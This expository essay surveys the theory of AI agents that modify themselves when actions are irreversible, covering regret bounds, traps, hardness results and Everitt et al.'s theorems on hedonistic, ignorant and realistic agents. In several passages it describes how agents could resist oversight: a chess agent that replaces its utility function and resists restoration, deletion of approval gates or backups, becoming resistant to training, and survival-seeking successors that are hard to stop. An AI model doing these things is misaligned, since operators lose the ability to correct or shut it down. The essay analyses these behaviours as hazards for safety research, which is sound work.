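# Limits on safe self-modification when actions cannot be reversed

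## What is being modified, and what cannot be undone

A self-modifying agent can change its own program: the code it runs, the goal it pursues, the way it learns or the procedure by which it decides. Researchers study when such a change is safe, meaning roughly that the changed agent does no worse by the original goal than the unchanged one would have done. Most of the work is mathematical and draws on reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from reward), computability theory, logic and statistics, but it has recently become practical too. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) describes a pattern common in systems built on language models, where the system proposes a patch to its code, a new prompt or a new set of trained weights, and an automated check determines whether to install it.

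Programmers usually test a change by trying it and reverting it if it fails. This may not work for a self-modifying agent, because the change may disable whatever would have reversed it, or the changed agent may do lasting damage before anyone notices the fault.

### The agent and its environment

In the standard model, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent picks an action, and the environment returns an observation. The history is the record of all actions and observations so far. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes an agent with three parts. Its policy is the rule that gives its next action from the history. Its utility function scores histories by how well they meet its goal. Its belief assigns a probability to each possible next observation, given any history and action.

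The agent receives utility at each step and values later steps less. It multiplies the next step's utility by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the following step's by γ², and so on. If each step yields at most 1, the total discounted utility of any future is at most 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99.

Many results assume a simpler kind of environment, the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of states, actions, rewards, and transition probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. It can contain traps, which are states from which the agent can never recover the reward it could still have had before entering. Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, gives the example of jumping off a cliff and counts traps among the main obstacles to any guarantee about learning.

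### What a rewrite can change

A rewrite is a change an agent makes to its own program, goals, learning rule or decision procedure. The successor is the agent after the rewrite. Everitt and colleagues model this by giving every action two parts: what the agent does to the world, and its choice of the policy (or utility function) it will use at the next step. An agent that does not modify itself chooses its current policy again.

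Ordinary learning does not count as a rewrite here, because a policy takes the whole history as its input. "Turn left until the evidence favours turning right" is therefore a single policy, even though the behaviour changes. A rewrite can also be accidental. Everitt and colleagues mention a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its own computer.

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, sort the possible targets of a rewrite into five:

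- the update rule by which the agent learns from data, including its settings and schedules;
- the representation, meaning the range of hypotheses the agent can express at all;
- the architecture, or how information flows between its parts;
- the computing substrate, including how much memory it has;
- the rule that selects and approves further rewrites.

*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) uses a similar list, but leaves out architecture and substrate and adds the agent's memory and the interface through which it receives its reward. The approval rule deserves the most attention because a mistake in it affects every later rewrite. A procedure that accepts or rejects a proposed rewrite is called a gate.

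Everitt and colleagues point out that, in a setting without rewrites, any policy is the best policy for some utility function, namely one that gives the highest score to whatever the policy prescribes. An agent whose behaviour changes can therefore end up with what amounts to a different goal, even if the code that states its goal stays the same. Value drift is a gradual change of this kind, over successive rewrites, in what the agent in effect pursues.

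### Three ways for a mistake to become permanent

The simplest case is an action in the world that the agent cannot undo, which need not involve any self-modification. Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, call an action irreversible if, in every state where the agent could take it, no plan exists that could lead back from each of its possible outcomes. They mainly study the many actions that fall short of this definition. In their example, a program shops on a user's behalf, and every operation costs 1 except returning a delivered item, which costs 10. Taking an item out of the cart costs 1. Reversing an order, so that the item is back in the cart, costs 3 if the shop has not yet shipped it (cancel, search again, add again) and 12 if it has. These are best-case costs, because the item can sell out between the search and the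 adding, which sends the program back to searching. The order is still reversible in the sense that the program eventually succeeds if it keeps trying, but the item can sell out any number of times, so no budget is sure to cover the cost.

Measuring reversibility from experience is even harder. *Learning to Undo* (2025) keeps a running estimate, for each action in each state, of how often the agent returns to that state within a fixed number of steps. This takes little compute, but it measures whether the agent did return rather than whether it could have. The agent also has to take an action before it can score it, so the estimate comes too late to help if the action leads into a trap.

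A rewrite can also prevent its own reversal. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent whose designers want it to play chess and who reward it, through a text interface, for legal moves and for wins. The interface has a bug that lets the agent replace its utility function with one that returns the maximum whatever happens. After the replacement, the agent values all board positions equally and has no reason to go back. It does have a reason to stop anyone from restoring the old function, since only that could lower its score. A rewrite could also remove the means of reversal, for instance by deleting the stored copy of the old program or by damaging the gate so that it no longer accepts corrections. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property* warns of a milder version, in which an agent that pursues its own measure of performance makes itself resistant to later training, so that human feedback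 loses its effect.

How permanent such a rewrite is depends on who else can intervene, and much of the theory simply assumes an answer. Everitt and colleagues consider only changes that the agent makes to itself, leaving out the possibility that its creator changes it back. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) likewise excludes any mechanism by which human operators could correct the agent. At the other extreme, *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) assumes that a language-model agent's internal state can always be rolled back by cutting off its working text at an earlier point. That is reasonable for the systems the paper studies, where software outside the agent does the cutting, but would not be for an agent that could rewrite that software.

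The remaining case is a fully reversible rewrite with irreversible effects on the world. Zhai and colleagues separate the agent's internal state from the state of the world and classify actions by their effect on the world. Reading a file changes nothing, and creating a file can be undone exactly. Sending an email cannot be undone, but a correction may make up for it. Settling a payment or deleting the only copy of some data cannot be remedied. Suppose an agent installs a faulty planning module and, within the hour, the modified agent deletes an archive that has no backup. The operator can restore the old module exactly, which in MDP terms recovers the policy, but the archive was part of the state and is still lost.

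Outside help can shrink this category. In *When to Ask for Help* (2022), "irreversible" means irreversible for the agent, which cannot leave the set of irreversible states on its own but can ask a human to reset the environment. Other work gives the agent a mentor, an outside adviser it can ask what to do in its current state. The mentor's advice is useful before a mistake, unlike a reset, which is useful afterward if one is possible.

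### A worked example

An agent earns 1 unit of reward per step and discounts by 0.99. If it leaves itself alone, its future is worth

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

A proposed rewrite would raise the reward to 1.1 per step, for a total of 110. But with probability q, the rewrite is defective and the successor earns nothing.

If nobody can undo the rewrite, its expected value is 110 × (1 − q) + 0 × q. This exceeds 100 only when q is below 1 − 100/110 = 1/11, or about 9.1%.

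Now suppose that someone finds the defect and restores the old program after 10 steps, at no further cost. The defective branch then consists of ten steps at zero followed by 1 per step for ever, which is worth 0.99¹⁰ × 100, or about 90.44. The rewrite pays when

110 × (1 − q) + 90.44 × q > 100,

which simplifies to 19.56 × q < 10, so q must be below about 51%. The agent can rationally accept a rewrite that is as likely as not to be broken.

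A good rewrite gains 10 in both cases, but the regret from a defective one differs. Regret is the reward an agent loses compared with a stated reference policy, which here is never rewriting. The regret is 9.56 if the operator undoes the defect after ten steps and 100 if nobody can undo it. Intermediate delays give intermediate thresholds.

| Steps until the old program is back | The rewrite pays if q is below |
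|---|---|
| 1 | 90.9% |
| 10 | 51.1% |
| 50 | 20.2% |
| 100 | 13.6% |
| never | 9.1% |

Greater patience raises the threshold for a rewrite that can be undone after ten steps, but not for a permanent one. With a discount factor of 0.999, ten lost steps matter much less, and the ten-step threshold rises from 51% to about 91%. The threshold for the permanent rewrite stays at exactly 1/11, because greater patience increases the gain and the loss by the same factor.

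The same arithmetic applies to the faulty planning module. Suppose the operator again restores the old program after ten steps, but a defective successor may by then have done damage that leaves the restored agent with nothing. If the chance of such damage is 10%, the threshold for q falls from 51% to 35%. At 50% the threshold is about 15%, and at 100% it is 9.1%, the same as with no backup.

### What the example takes for granted

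The agent in the example knows q, knows whether an undo is available, and earns a reward that measures what its designers care about. The results on self-modification depend largely on what happens when assumptions like these fail.

The most obvious failure is limited computation. Theorists often start from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, but Kosoy notes that AIXI is uncomputable, so real agents can only approximate it. Tětek and colleagues model this as an agent that does not always choose the best action, and they bound the size of its errors by ε. They study errors in the agent's model of the world, its grasp of human values and its discount factor in the same way.

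Limited computation also constrains the gate. It must decide in finite time, although the program it examines may run forever. Moser and colleagues call a gate sound if it never accepts a bad rewrite and complete if it never rejects a good one. (Logicians also call a formal system "sound" if it proves only true statements.) *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) instead uses the rates at which the gate accepts unsafe changes and good ones.

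A second assumption is that the agent and its gate measure the true goal. In practice they use a proxy, such as a test suite or a learned reward model. Moser and colleagues distinguish a program's true score, which may be impossible to compute, from the result of the check used in its place. In the example, the 1.1 might be the successor's test result while its true score is 0.9. No alarm would then sound after ten steps or a thousand, and a reversible rewrite would stay in place because nobody saw a reason to undo it.

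The model also separates the agent from its environment. The agent changes itself only through a special component of its actions, and Everitt and colleagues assume that these changes do not affect what the environment does next. Real agents run on physical hardware, and they might change themselves by exploiting a bug or influencing the person who maintains them. Tětek and colleagues concede that when an agent is part of its environment, no clear boundary separates the two, so it is unclear, and perhaps undefinable, what counts as self-modification. I don't think this is a reason to discard the model, but a guarantee proved about a labelled "rewrite" action does not automatically cover cases like the rover and the rock.

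Finally, the example assumes that the true environment is among the hypotheses the agent considers. When it is not, the learning problem is called nonrealizable. Kosoy argues that this is normal for any agent with limited computing power, because such an agent can use only hypotheses it is able to simulate, and it cannot simulate the whole world. Nonrealizability is harder to avoid when the environment contains other agents. If Alice predicts Bob by simulating him, and Bob is simulating Alice, the computation never ends.

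An agent that reasons well can still make a harmful permanent rewrite if its beliefs are wrong. An agent is Bayes-optimal if it does best on average under its own prior beliefs, whether or not these are right. Suppose it believes that q is 5% when the true figure is 15%. It goes ahead with the permanent rewrite because it expects 104.5, but the true average is 93.5, which is worse than doing nothing. With the ten-step undo, it expects about 109 and gets about 107 on average, so the same error does little harm. Ten steps without reward are also evidence that its estimate of q was too low, and the restored agent can use that evidence when it considers the next rewrite.

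## Why irreversible actions defeat ordinary learning guarantees

A learning guarantee is a proof that an agent will do well in an environment it does not know at the start. In reinforcement learning, it is usually an upper bound on regret, which is how much less reward the agent collects than the best policy for the true environment would. Theorists do not expect zero regret, because the agent has to explore. They require only that regret be sublinear, meaning that it grows more slowly than the number of steps T. For example, if the reward per step is at most 1 and the regret is 10√T, the agent loses 1,000 units of reward over 10,000 steps, or 10% of the maximum possible. Over a million steps, it loses 10,000 units, or 1%. The average loss per step shrinks towards zero, and in that sense the agent learns its environment.

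### How a standard guarantee works

At each step, an agent can press button A or button B. One button gives a reward of 1 at every press and the other gives nothing. The agent presses A once, keeps pressing it if it gives the reward, and otherwise switches to B. Its regret is at most 1, however long it continues. If the rewards are random, the agent needs many presses to tell the buttons apart, but each mistake still loses little reward and the agent makes mistakes less often over time.

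In an MDP, a mistake can affect more than one step, because the agent may land in a bad state and have to get back. The usual remedy is to assume that the MDP is communicating, which means that the agent can reach every state from every other. The diameter of an MDP is the expected number of steps that the longest such trip takes by the best route. If the diameter is 50, an agent that knows the routes loses roughly 5,000 units of reward at most from a hundred wrong turns. That is half of what it could earn in 10,000 steps, but only 0.5% of what it could earn in a million. Kosoy points out in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that regret bounds for a single unbroken run grow with the diameter. If even one state has no way back, the diameter is infinite and the bound is useless.

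Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, argue that nearly all of learning theory assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that an agent can recover from any error. A self-driving car, for example, cannot make up for a crash by driving well afterward. Some theorists make errors recoverable by regularly returning the agent to its starting state. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, objects that this approach accepts many fatal mistakes during training, which is unacceptable when the agent controls a spacecraft or performs surgery. Training in a simulator helps only if the simulator reproduces the details that matter.

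A way back may also be too hard to find, even if it exists. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* gives an example in which an agent types a password one binary digit at a time, learns only at the end whether it was right, and returns to the beginning if it was wrong. With 20 digits, an agent that knew the password could get in within 20 steps, so the diameter is small. An agent that does not know it needs about 524,000 attempts on average, or some 10 million steps. A rewrite that locked the old program behind an unknown 20-digit key would therefore be reversible in the formal sense. So would one that used a 128-digit key, but finding that key would take longer than any agent could wait.

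### The proof with two environments

Now suppose the first action can't be undone. In environment X, action A leads to a reward of 1 at every step forever, and action B leads to 0 forever. In environment Y, the rewards are swapped. Plaut and colleagues call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

| First action | Total reward in X | Total reward in Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | T | 0 |
| B | 0 | T |

The best policy in each environment earns T. Before its first action, the agent has seen nothing that distinguishes X from Y, so it must take A with the same probability p in both. Its expected regret is (1 − p)T in X and pT in Y, which add up to T for any p. Its expected regret is therefore at least T/2 in at least one environment, and averages T/2 if X and Y are equally likely. This regret is linear in T, so no algorithm has sublinear regret in both environments. Unlimited computing power would not help,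 because the agent can get the information it lacks only by acting.

Kosoy uses a slightly different pair of environments. In each, the right action gives a reward of 1 and lets the agent choose again, while the wrong action leads to a state that gives a reward of 0 forever. The agent still learns which action is right only from its first choice, so the same argument applies. She also proves her results with discounted rewards, multiplied by 1 − γ so that regret lies between 0 and 1. A wrong first choice then results in a regret of 1 for every value of γ, so making the agent more patient does not reduce it.

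Her formal definition of a trap uses the same scale. An action avoids traps if, in the limit as γ approaches 1, the agent can still obtain as much after taking it as it could before. Wasting ten steps makes no difference in that limit, so it is not a trap. A permanent loss that the agent could not have avoided is not a trap either, because none of its choices made things worse.

The result also depends on whether any agent could know in advance which button leads to Heaven. Suppose a fair coin inside the environment decides this after the agent has chosen. There is then only one environment, and even a policy designed for it earns T/2 on average. The agent's expected reward is the same as before, but its regret is zero, because regret measures only what the agent loses by not knowing something that a better-informed agent could have known.

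### Rewrites as transitions

Everitt and colleagues treat the choice of the next policy as part of each action. Their model needs only a small extension to include the program in the state. Each state is then a pair (w, m), where w describes the world and m is the program now running. An ordinary action changes w, and rewriting the program changes m.

The program m also chooses the agent's actions, so a successor might have a command that restores the old program and never use it, as with the chess agent that had replaced its utility function. To the original agent, the successor's later behavior is part of the environment. If neither the successor nor anyone else will revise the new program, the rewrite is the original agent's last choice. That choice leads into a trap if the successor earns less in the long run than the agent could have earned otherwise, so a final rewrite that installs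 the best possible program is irreversible but not a trap.

The impossibility result for rewrites is an inference from these definitions. Suppose an agent must choose between two rewrites that it cannot test, perhaps because its present program cannot run on the hardware about to replace its own. In environment X, the first successor earns 1 per step forever and the second earns 0. In environment Y, the rewards are swapped. Neither successor will revise itself. This is the table above with "rewrite" in place of "action", so every policy for choosing rewrites has a regret of at least T/2 in one of the environments.

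Usually the agent can also keep its present program, which limits the damage but does not restore the guarantee. In the earlier example, without discounting, the present program earns 1 per step, a good rewrite earns 1.1 and a defective one earns nothing. Over T steps, an agent that never rewrites loses 0.1T if the rewrite was good, and one that rewrites at once loses T if it was defective. If the agent rewrites at the start with probability p, its expected regret is 0.1(1 − p)T in the first case and pT in the second. Both equal T/11, or about 9% of T, when p = 1/11. No policy guarantees less, and waiting does not help as long as it brings no evidence. If an operator restored the old program after ten steps, the agent could try the rewrite and lose at most 10 units, whatever T was.

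Testing rewrites before choosing one reduces the agent's expected loss, but the loss still grows linearly with T if the test has a fixed error rate. Suppose the agent can run one test that identifies the better of two rewrites 95% of the time. With equal priors, its expected loss falls from 0.5T to 0.05T. For sublinear regret, the chance of error has to keep shrinking as T grows, so an agent with a longer future needs a more reliable test before it makes the same change.

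### Planning when the agent knows where traps might be

An agent without a regret guarantee can still aim to be Bayes-optimal. If it gives X a probability of 0.95, it takes action A and expects to lose 0.05T, although it will lose everything if Y is true. Bayes-optimality remains well defined when there are traps, but the agent may be unable to compute the Bayes-optimal policy.

In posterior sampling, an agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, updates its beliefs and draws again. Kosoy observes in the post *Computational complexity of RL with traps* that, without traps, this method approaches Bayes-optimality with a reasonable amount of computation for a short list of small MDPs, but that with traps, the agent will almost certainly enter any trap, given enough time. Suppose the agent gives a 1% probability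 to a hypothesis under which some fatal action is the best one, and only taking that action would show that the hypothesis is false. Each draw then carries a 1% risk, so the chance that the agent has taken the action is 63% after 100 draws and above 99% after 500.

No replacement for posterior sampling is likely to work in general. Kosoy states in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that, once traps are allowed, even approximating the Bayes-optimal policy is NP-hard for a small number of deterministic hypotheses. (An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and nobody knows a fast way to solve one.) The claim comes from the post, which first presented the question as open and then credited an answer with a proof. According to the post, the hardness holds for approximations down to an error on the order of one divided by the number of hypotheses.

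A simple construction shows how such a proof can work. It starts with m clauses about n true-or-false variables, such as "x or not y". Each clause defines one hypothesis about the environment, and the agent considers all m equally likely. The agent goes through the variables in order, setting each to true or false. As soon as a setting satisfies the actual environment's clause, the agent passes to Heaven. If it sets every variable without satisfying the clause, it falls into Hell. Each hypothesis is a deterministic MDP with only n + 2 states.

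Along the way the agent learns only that it has not yet reached Heaven. A deterministic policy therefore amounts to a fixed list of variable settings, and its chance of reaching Heaven is the share of clauses that the list satisfies. To be Bayes-optimal over a long future, the agent has to find the list that satisfies the most clauses, which is NP-hard. Even with three variables per clause, deciding whether some list satisfies every clause is NP-hard. If none does, the agent's chance of reaching Heaven is at most 1 − 1/m, where m is the number of clauses, so a planner that always came within less than 1/m of the best policy could be used to decide whether such a list exists. This matches the form of the bound in Kosoy's post.

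With the four clauses "x or y", "x or not y", "not x or y" and "not x or not y", every setting of x and y violates exactly one clause, so the agent's best chance of reaching Heaven is 75%. If the agent could return from Hell once, it could set every variable to true on the first attempt and to false on the second, and one of the two settings would satisfy whichever clause applies. This works for any number of variables and clauses, so the problem is computationally hard only because the agent has a single attempt.

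A "small" list of hypotheses here means one that grows moderately with the size of the problem, as the list of clauses does. The hardness result concerns such lists and does not apply to an agent choosing between two or three possibilities. For a fixed number k of deterministic hypotheses, the agent can find the exact optimum by tracking which hypotheses it has ruled out, which gives at most 2ᵏ combinations per state. That is 1,024 for ten hypotheses and more than 10³⁰ for a hundred.

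*Learning in Multi-Player Stochastic Games* (2022) proves a related result about finding one policy with the highest average reward across a set of MDPs. Approximating the best average reward to within any factor better than 7/8 is NP-hard. The proof also uses a reduction from three-variable clauses. Setting the variables by coin flips satisfies 7/8 of such clauses on average.

Exact planning may be harder still. In a latent MDP, chance selects one of finitely many MDPs at the start of each episode, and the agent never sees which (*Horizon-Free and Variance-Dependent Reinforcement Learning for Latent Markov Decision Processes*, 2022). The best policy may have to depend on the whole history, and finding it is PSPACE-hard, which means at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, including all of NP. *Near-Optimal Learning and Planning in Separated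 Latent MDPs* (2024) credits this result to Steimle and colleagues (2021) and stresses that it holds even when the agent knows all the MDPs in advance. Kosoy had listed as an open question whether Bayes-optimal planning is PSPACE-hard, and thought that good approximations would be much less likely if it was. The latent-MDP result suggests that it is, at least for exact planning when transitions are random.

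These hardness results describe the worst case. Many planning problems are easy, and Kosoy proposes searching for approximation methods that do as well as the results permit. But an agent cannot assume that its next decision about modifying itself will be easy.

### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

In a nonrealizable problem, the agent may be certain of something false. Suppose all its hypotheses agree that action A is harmless, and it takes A expecting to lose nothing. If the true environment differs from those hypotheses only in what A does, the agent could not have learned from any earlier observation that A was harmful.

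In a communicating environment, the agent tends to correct such an error, because it notices that its predictions fail and can switch to the hypothesis that fits best. Guarantees exist for this situation, although *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes nonrealizable reinforcement learning as much less well understood than nonrealizable classification or prediction. The typical bound has a sublinear term and a term that grows linearly with T, in proportion to the distance between the true environment and the nearest hypothesis. An agent that loses 0.001 units per step to this mismatch loses 1,000 units over a million steps, which may well be acceptable.

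With traps, an agent can lose everything even when its model is almost entirely correct. If a hypothesis gets a million transitions right and one wrong, and the wrong one leads to Hell, the agent loses nearly all of T even though the hypothesis looks like an excellent approximation. A distance measure that accounted for such consequences would put the hypothesis far from the truth, and the linear part of the bound would then be as large as the total reward. An agent can check how well its model fits the past, but it cannot tell from that fit how much reward it could lose because of the remaining error.

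Other agents make both problems worse. They are hard to include among the hypotheses, as the case of Alice and Bob showed, and their memories make the environment irreversible. An agent that deceives a trading partner cannot return to the state in which the partner had never been deceived, unless it can erase the partner's memory.

### Guarantees that a ruined agent can satisfy

One response is to use weaker criteria. Plaut and colleagues discuss a group of criteria that measure only how well an agent does from its current situation, whatever happened before. The best known is asymptotic optimality, which they attribute to Lattimore and Hutter (2011). After any history h, let V*(h) be the highest expected future reward still obtainable, and let V(h) be the expected future reward under the agent's own policy. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if V*(h) − V(h) goes to zero as the history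 lengthens, and weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this difference over time goes to zero.

An agent that always takes action A reaches Heaven in environment X and does as well as possible. In Y it reaches Hell, where no policy can obtain any reward, so V* and V are both zero and the difference between them is immediately zero. The agent is therefore asymptotically optimal in both environments, although its regret in Y is T. Asymptotic optimality measures only how well the agent uses the opportunities it has left, so it doesn't penalize the agent for losing the others.

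Demanding asymptotic optimality across a wide range of environments can make an agent more dangerous. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) presents an agent called Inq that is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, provided it looks only a bounded distance ahead. Inq is more likely to go on an exploratory expedition the more it expects to learn from it. No other reinforcement learning agent had as strong an optimality guarantee at the time. It was an open question whether an agent with an unbounded horizon could have the same guarantee.

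Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that an asymptotically optimal agent must try everything infinitely often. Roughly, an agent that gave up some course of action for good would fail in any environment where that course later became the best one, and it cannot rule out being in such an environment. The proof needs an assumption about how difficult the environment is. Some such condition is unavoidable, since an agent already sure of getting the maximum reward forever would have no reason to try anything else.

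From this, Cohen, Catt and Hutter derived that every conceivable event eventually either happens or becomes inaccessible. "Inaccessible" means that after some time the agent will never again have a recognizable opportunity to bring the event about with even a small fixed probability. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is either destroyed or becomes permanently unable to destroy itself, which they call being incapacitated. They concede that the word does not suit a chess program, which never had the power to destroy itself. It does suit a robot that moves about in the world, since a robot that can no longer find any way to damage itself has probably lost most of its other abilities too.

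The theorem covers events in general, so it should also apply to rewrites, although this is again an inference. For example, under the same assumption, an asymptotically optimal agent that keeps the power to delete its own gate will eventually delete it. A designer who wants the agent to keep both the gate and the power to modify it has to give up asymptotic optimality.

### Do people refute the argument?

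Most people learn a great deal without being killed, even though they live among cliffs, poisons and high voltages. This looks like a counterexample to the impossibility proof. The usual explanations are that people foresee dangers by reasoning and that most mistakes are not fatal.

In many cases, the proof does not apply to an agent that can reason, because one of its premises no longer holds. A person at the edge of a cliff who has seen stones fall does not think jumping is as likely to be harmless as fatal. In formal terms, the person starts with prior knowledge, and Kosoy accepts that an agent can manage traps only with such knowledge. The knowledge may have to be extensive. Plaut and colleagues describe work in which the agent is told exactly which actions cause catastrophe, and other work in which it starts with a fully safe policy and has periodic resets. In their own work, a mentor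 supplies the knowledge instead, as in Kosoy's.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* outlines a way to turn the cliff example into a guarantee. The agent starts with some actions it knows are safe, and exploring them may reveal more safe actions, which it can explore in turn. The guarantee would compare the agent with the best policy that uses only safe actions it could discover this way. This standard is attainable but lower. In the "Heaven or Hell" problem with a third option of doing nothing, no safe action reveals which button is which, so an agent that never presses either one fully satisfies the guarantee. Kosoy also expects that an agent with a rich set of hypotheses could establish the safety of new actions only approximately.

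Wrong prior knowledge can also make an agent permanently too cautious. An agent convinced that any change to its memory system will destroy it never makes such a change, so it never sees the evidence that would correct this belief.

The second explanation, that the world is forgiving, is partly true. It is hard for one person acting at random to do lasting damage to humanity. When someone dies from eating a poisonous mushroom, others learn to avoid it. Human history therefore resembles learning with resets, in which each life is an episode. But the reset benefits the population and not the person who died, which is the kind of loss that Kosoy objected to in episodic learning. The historical record is also biased, because only survivors can consult it, and most species that ever lived are extinct. Past safety also does not carry over to much more powerful actions such as nuclear war, which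 people cannot learn about by trial and error as they did with fire.

The forgiving-world explanation is even weaker for self-modification. Physical damage usually stays local, and most small disturbances die away. Programs have less of this protection, since a single wrong character can stop one from running. A population of agents could learn from one another's failures, as humans do, by letting one copy try a rewrite while the others watch. But if the agent installs a faulty rewrite on every copy at once, no unmodified copy is left to learn from the failure.

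## When a perfect optimiser keeps its goals

An agent that cannot safely try out changes to itself has to judge them by their expected consequences. If it does this perfectly, it usually has a strong reason to keep its current goals. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that almost all self-improving systems will protect their utility functions from modification. He called this a drive, meaning a tendency that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract it.

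*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a 2008 conference talk, gives the example of an agent that loves books. If an arsonist suggests that it adopt the goal of burning them, the agent can foresee that it would then destroy what it now values, so the change is a terrible idea by its present goal. Adopting a new goal is also far more serious than one bad action, because it affects every later decision. Omohundro therefore expected such agents to study themselves closely before changing anything, and to write their goals down explicitly so that later versions would not lose them by accident.

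He did not think designers could simply forbid rewriting. An agent averse to altering its own source code could build a second agent to run the altered computation, or add an interpreter on top of its code and change only what the interpreter runs. Everitt and colleagues likewise consider it more robust to build an agent that does not want to make harmful rewrites than to keep it from learning how to make them.

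### Early formal versions

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) gives a formula for an agent whose code is part of its environment, so that both the agent and the environment can change it. To evaluate an action, the agent predicts which code will be running afterward and assumes that this code will choose the later actions. The agent scores the results with its original utility function. Ring and Orseau present their conclusions about such agents as arguments rather than theorems.

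Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proved that a similar agent never changes its policy (Proposition 4). The agent's policy, π\*, outputs an action together with the policy to use next, and it picks the pair with the highest expected utility. If several pairs tie and one of them keeps π\*, it keeps π\*. If switching to some other policy π′ were strictly better, π′ would have to do better than π\* after at least one possible next observation. But π′ can only output a pair at that point, and π\* would output the best pair, so π′ cannot do better.

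The proof assumes that the environment cannot access the agent's program and that the discount factor is constant. An agent that discounts future rewards differently may want to constrain its successor. Suppose an agent counts only today's and tomorrow's rewards, and on Tuesday it can either take 1 unit immediately or wait and get 3 on Wednesday. On Tuesday it would prefer to wait. But on Monday it does not count Wednesday's reward, so it would rewrite itself to take the 1 unit on Tuesday.

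Whether an optimal agent keeps its goals also depends on how it breaks ties. Everitt and colleagues point out that Hibbard's result establishes only that some optimal policy does not modify itself. Other optimal policies might break ties differently, and the result would hold even for an agent that did not understand what self-modification does.

### Three ways to value a rewrite

In the model of Everitt and colleagues, each action pairs something the agent does to the world, a, with its next policy, π′, or its next utility function, u′. If the agent changes its utility function, its successor follows the best policy for the new one. The agent can make any rewrite at any step. Everitt and colleagues deliberately overestimate what real agents can do, because an agent that declines harmful rewrites when all of them are available will also decline them when only a few are.

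An agent's performance is the utility it can really expect by its original utility function, given the policies that will actually be in control. Whether it performs well depends on the value function by which it compares pairs. Write h for the history after the action and the next observation, u for the current utility function, π for the current policy, and E for the average over observations according to the agent's beliefs. The three candidates are:

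- **Hedonistic:** E[u′(h) + γV(h)]. The agent scores each step with the utility function it will have after that step.
- **Ignorant:** E[u(h) + γV^π(h)]. The agent scores everything with its current utility function and assumes that its current policy will go on choosing its actions.
- **Realistic:** E[u(h) + γV^π′(h)]. The agent scores everything with its current utility function but predicts that the successor's policy will choose.

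If the agent cannot modify itself, then u′ = u and π′ = π, and the three formulas give the same values. A designer therefore cannot determine which kind of agent they have built by testing it in such a setting.

The chess agent that can set its utility to a constant 1 shows the difference. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99, good play earns an average of 0.6 per step, and a player who doesn't care about the game earns 0.05. In the model, a rewrite accompanies a move, so the agent can still make a good move on the step when it changes its utility function.

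| Value function | Keep the utility function | Set it to 1 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 60 | 100 | Rewrite |
| Ignorant | 60 | 60 | Either |
| Realistic | 60 | 5.55 | Keep |

The realistic figure is 0.6 for the present move plus 0.99 × 5 for everything after it. This is also the true performance of any of the three agents that makes the rewrite.

### Theorem 14: hedonistic agents rewrite themselves

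Theorem 14 covers the top row of the table. A policy that always installs the constant function has the maximum possible expected utility, 1/(1 − γ), after every history, so it is optimal. Only policies that also have maximum expected utility at every step can match it.

Better foresight would not fix this fault. Everitt and colleagues note that an equivalent theorem holds for a hedonistic agent that correctly predicts how its successor will act. The agent predicts that its successor will play chess badly, but the new utility function gives bad play a score of 1.

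In the worst case, the successor becomes a survival agent, which seeks only to keep existing and collecting its score, and could be hard to stop. In milder cases, it is indifferent to being shut down. The outcome depends on details that the theorem does not settle.

### Theorem 15: ignorant agents are indifferent

Take two policies that differ only in the rewrite they make after one particular history. Both take the same action in the world, so the agent expects the same observations and the same immediate utility. It also expects the same later actions, because it assumes that its current policy will choose them. The two policies therefore have equal value, which is Theorem 15. (The proof restricts attention to policies that do not look at past rewrites when they choose an action.)

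An ignorant agent has no reason either to damage itself or to avoid doing so. If its arbitrary choices have a 1 in 1,000 chance at each step of installing a program that cannot act, it has less than a 1% chance of still working after 5,000 steps. In the chess case, if the command took up a turn, the agent would avoid it, but only because it would lose the 0.6 it expects from a proper move. Everitt and colleagues expect this kind of agent to result when designers treat the agent as separate from a world that its actions can affect.

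### Theorem 16: realistic agents make only harmless rewrites

Theorem 16 concerns an agent whose initial policy π₁ is optimal by the realistic value function. Let πₜ be the policy in control at step t, possibly after many rewrites, and let Q₁ be the realistic value of an action by the original utility function. After every history h that the agent reaches by its own choices,

Q₁(h, πₜ(h)) = Q₁(h, π₁(h)).

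In other words, each successor's choice is exactly as good, by the original goal, as the choice the original policy would have made.

The proof is by induction. Suppose that the current policy is optimal and chooses the pair (a, π′), although π′ would act suboptimally after some possible observation. It could instead have chosen (a, π₁), which has the same immediate effect on the world and the same immediate utility. That pair does at least as well after every observation and strictly better after the one where π′ is suboptimal. So (a, π′) was not the best pair, which contradicts the assumption that the current policy is optimal. The next policy must therefore be optimal too, and the same reasoning applies to the policy after it.

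This theorem closes the gap in Hibbard's result because it holds for every optimal policy, however ties are broken. Everitt and colleagues concede that it is nearly a tautology to say a realistic agent performs well, since its value function is defined to match the measure of performance. The theorem also shows that the agent's successors will not reduce that performance.

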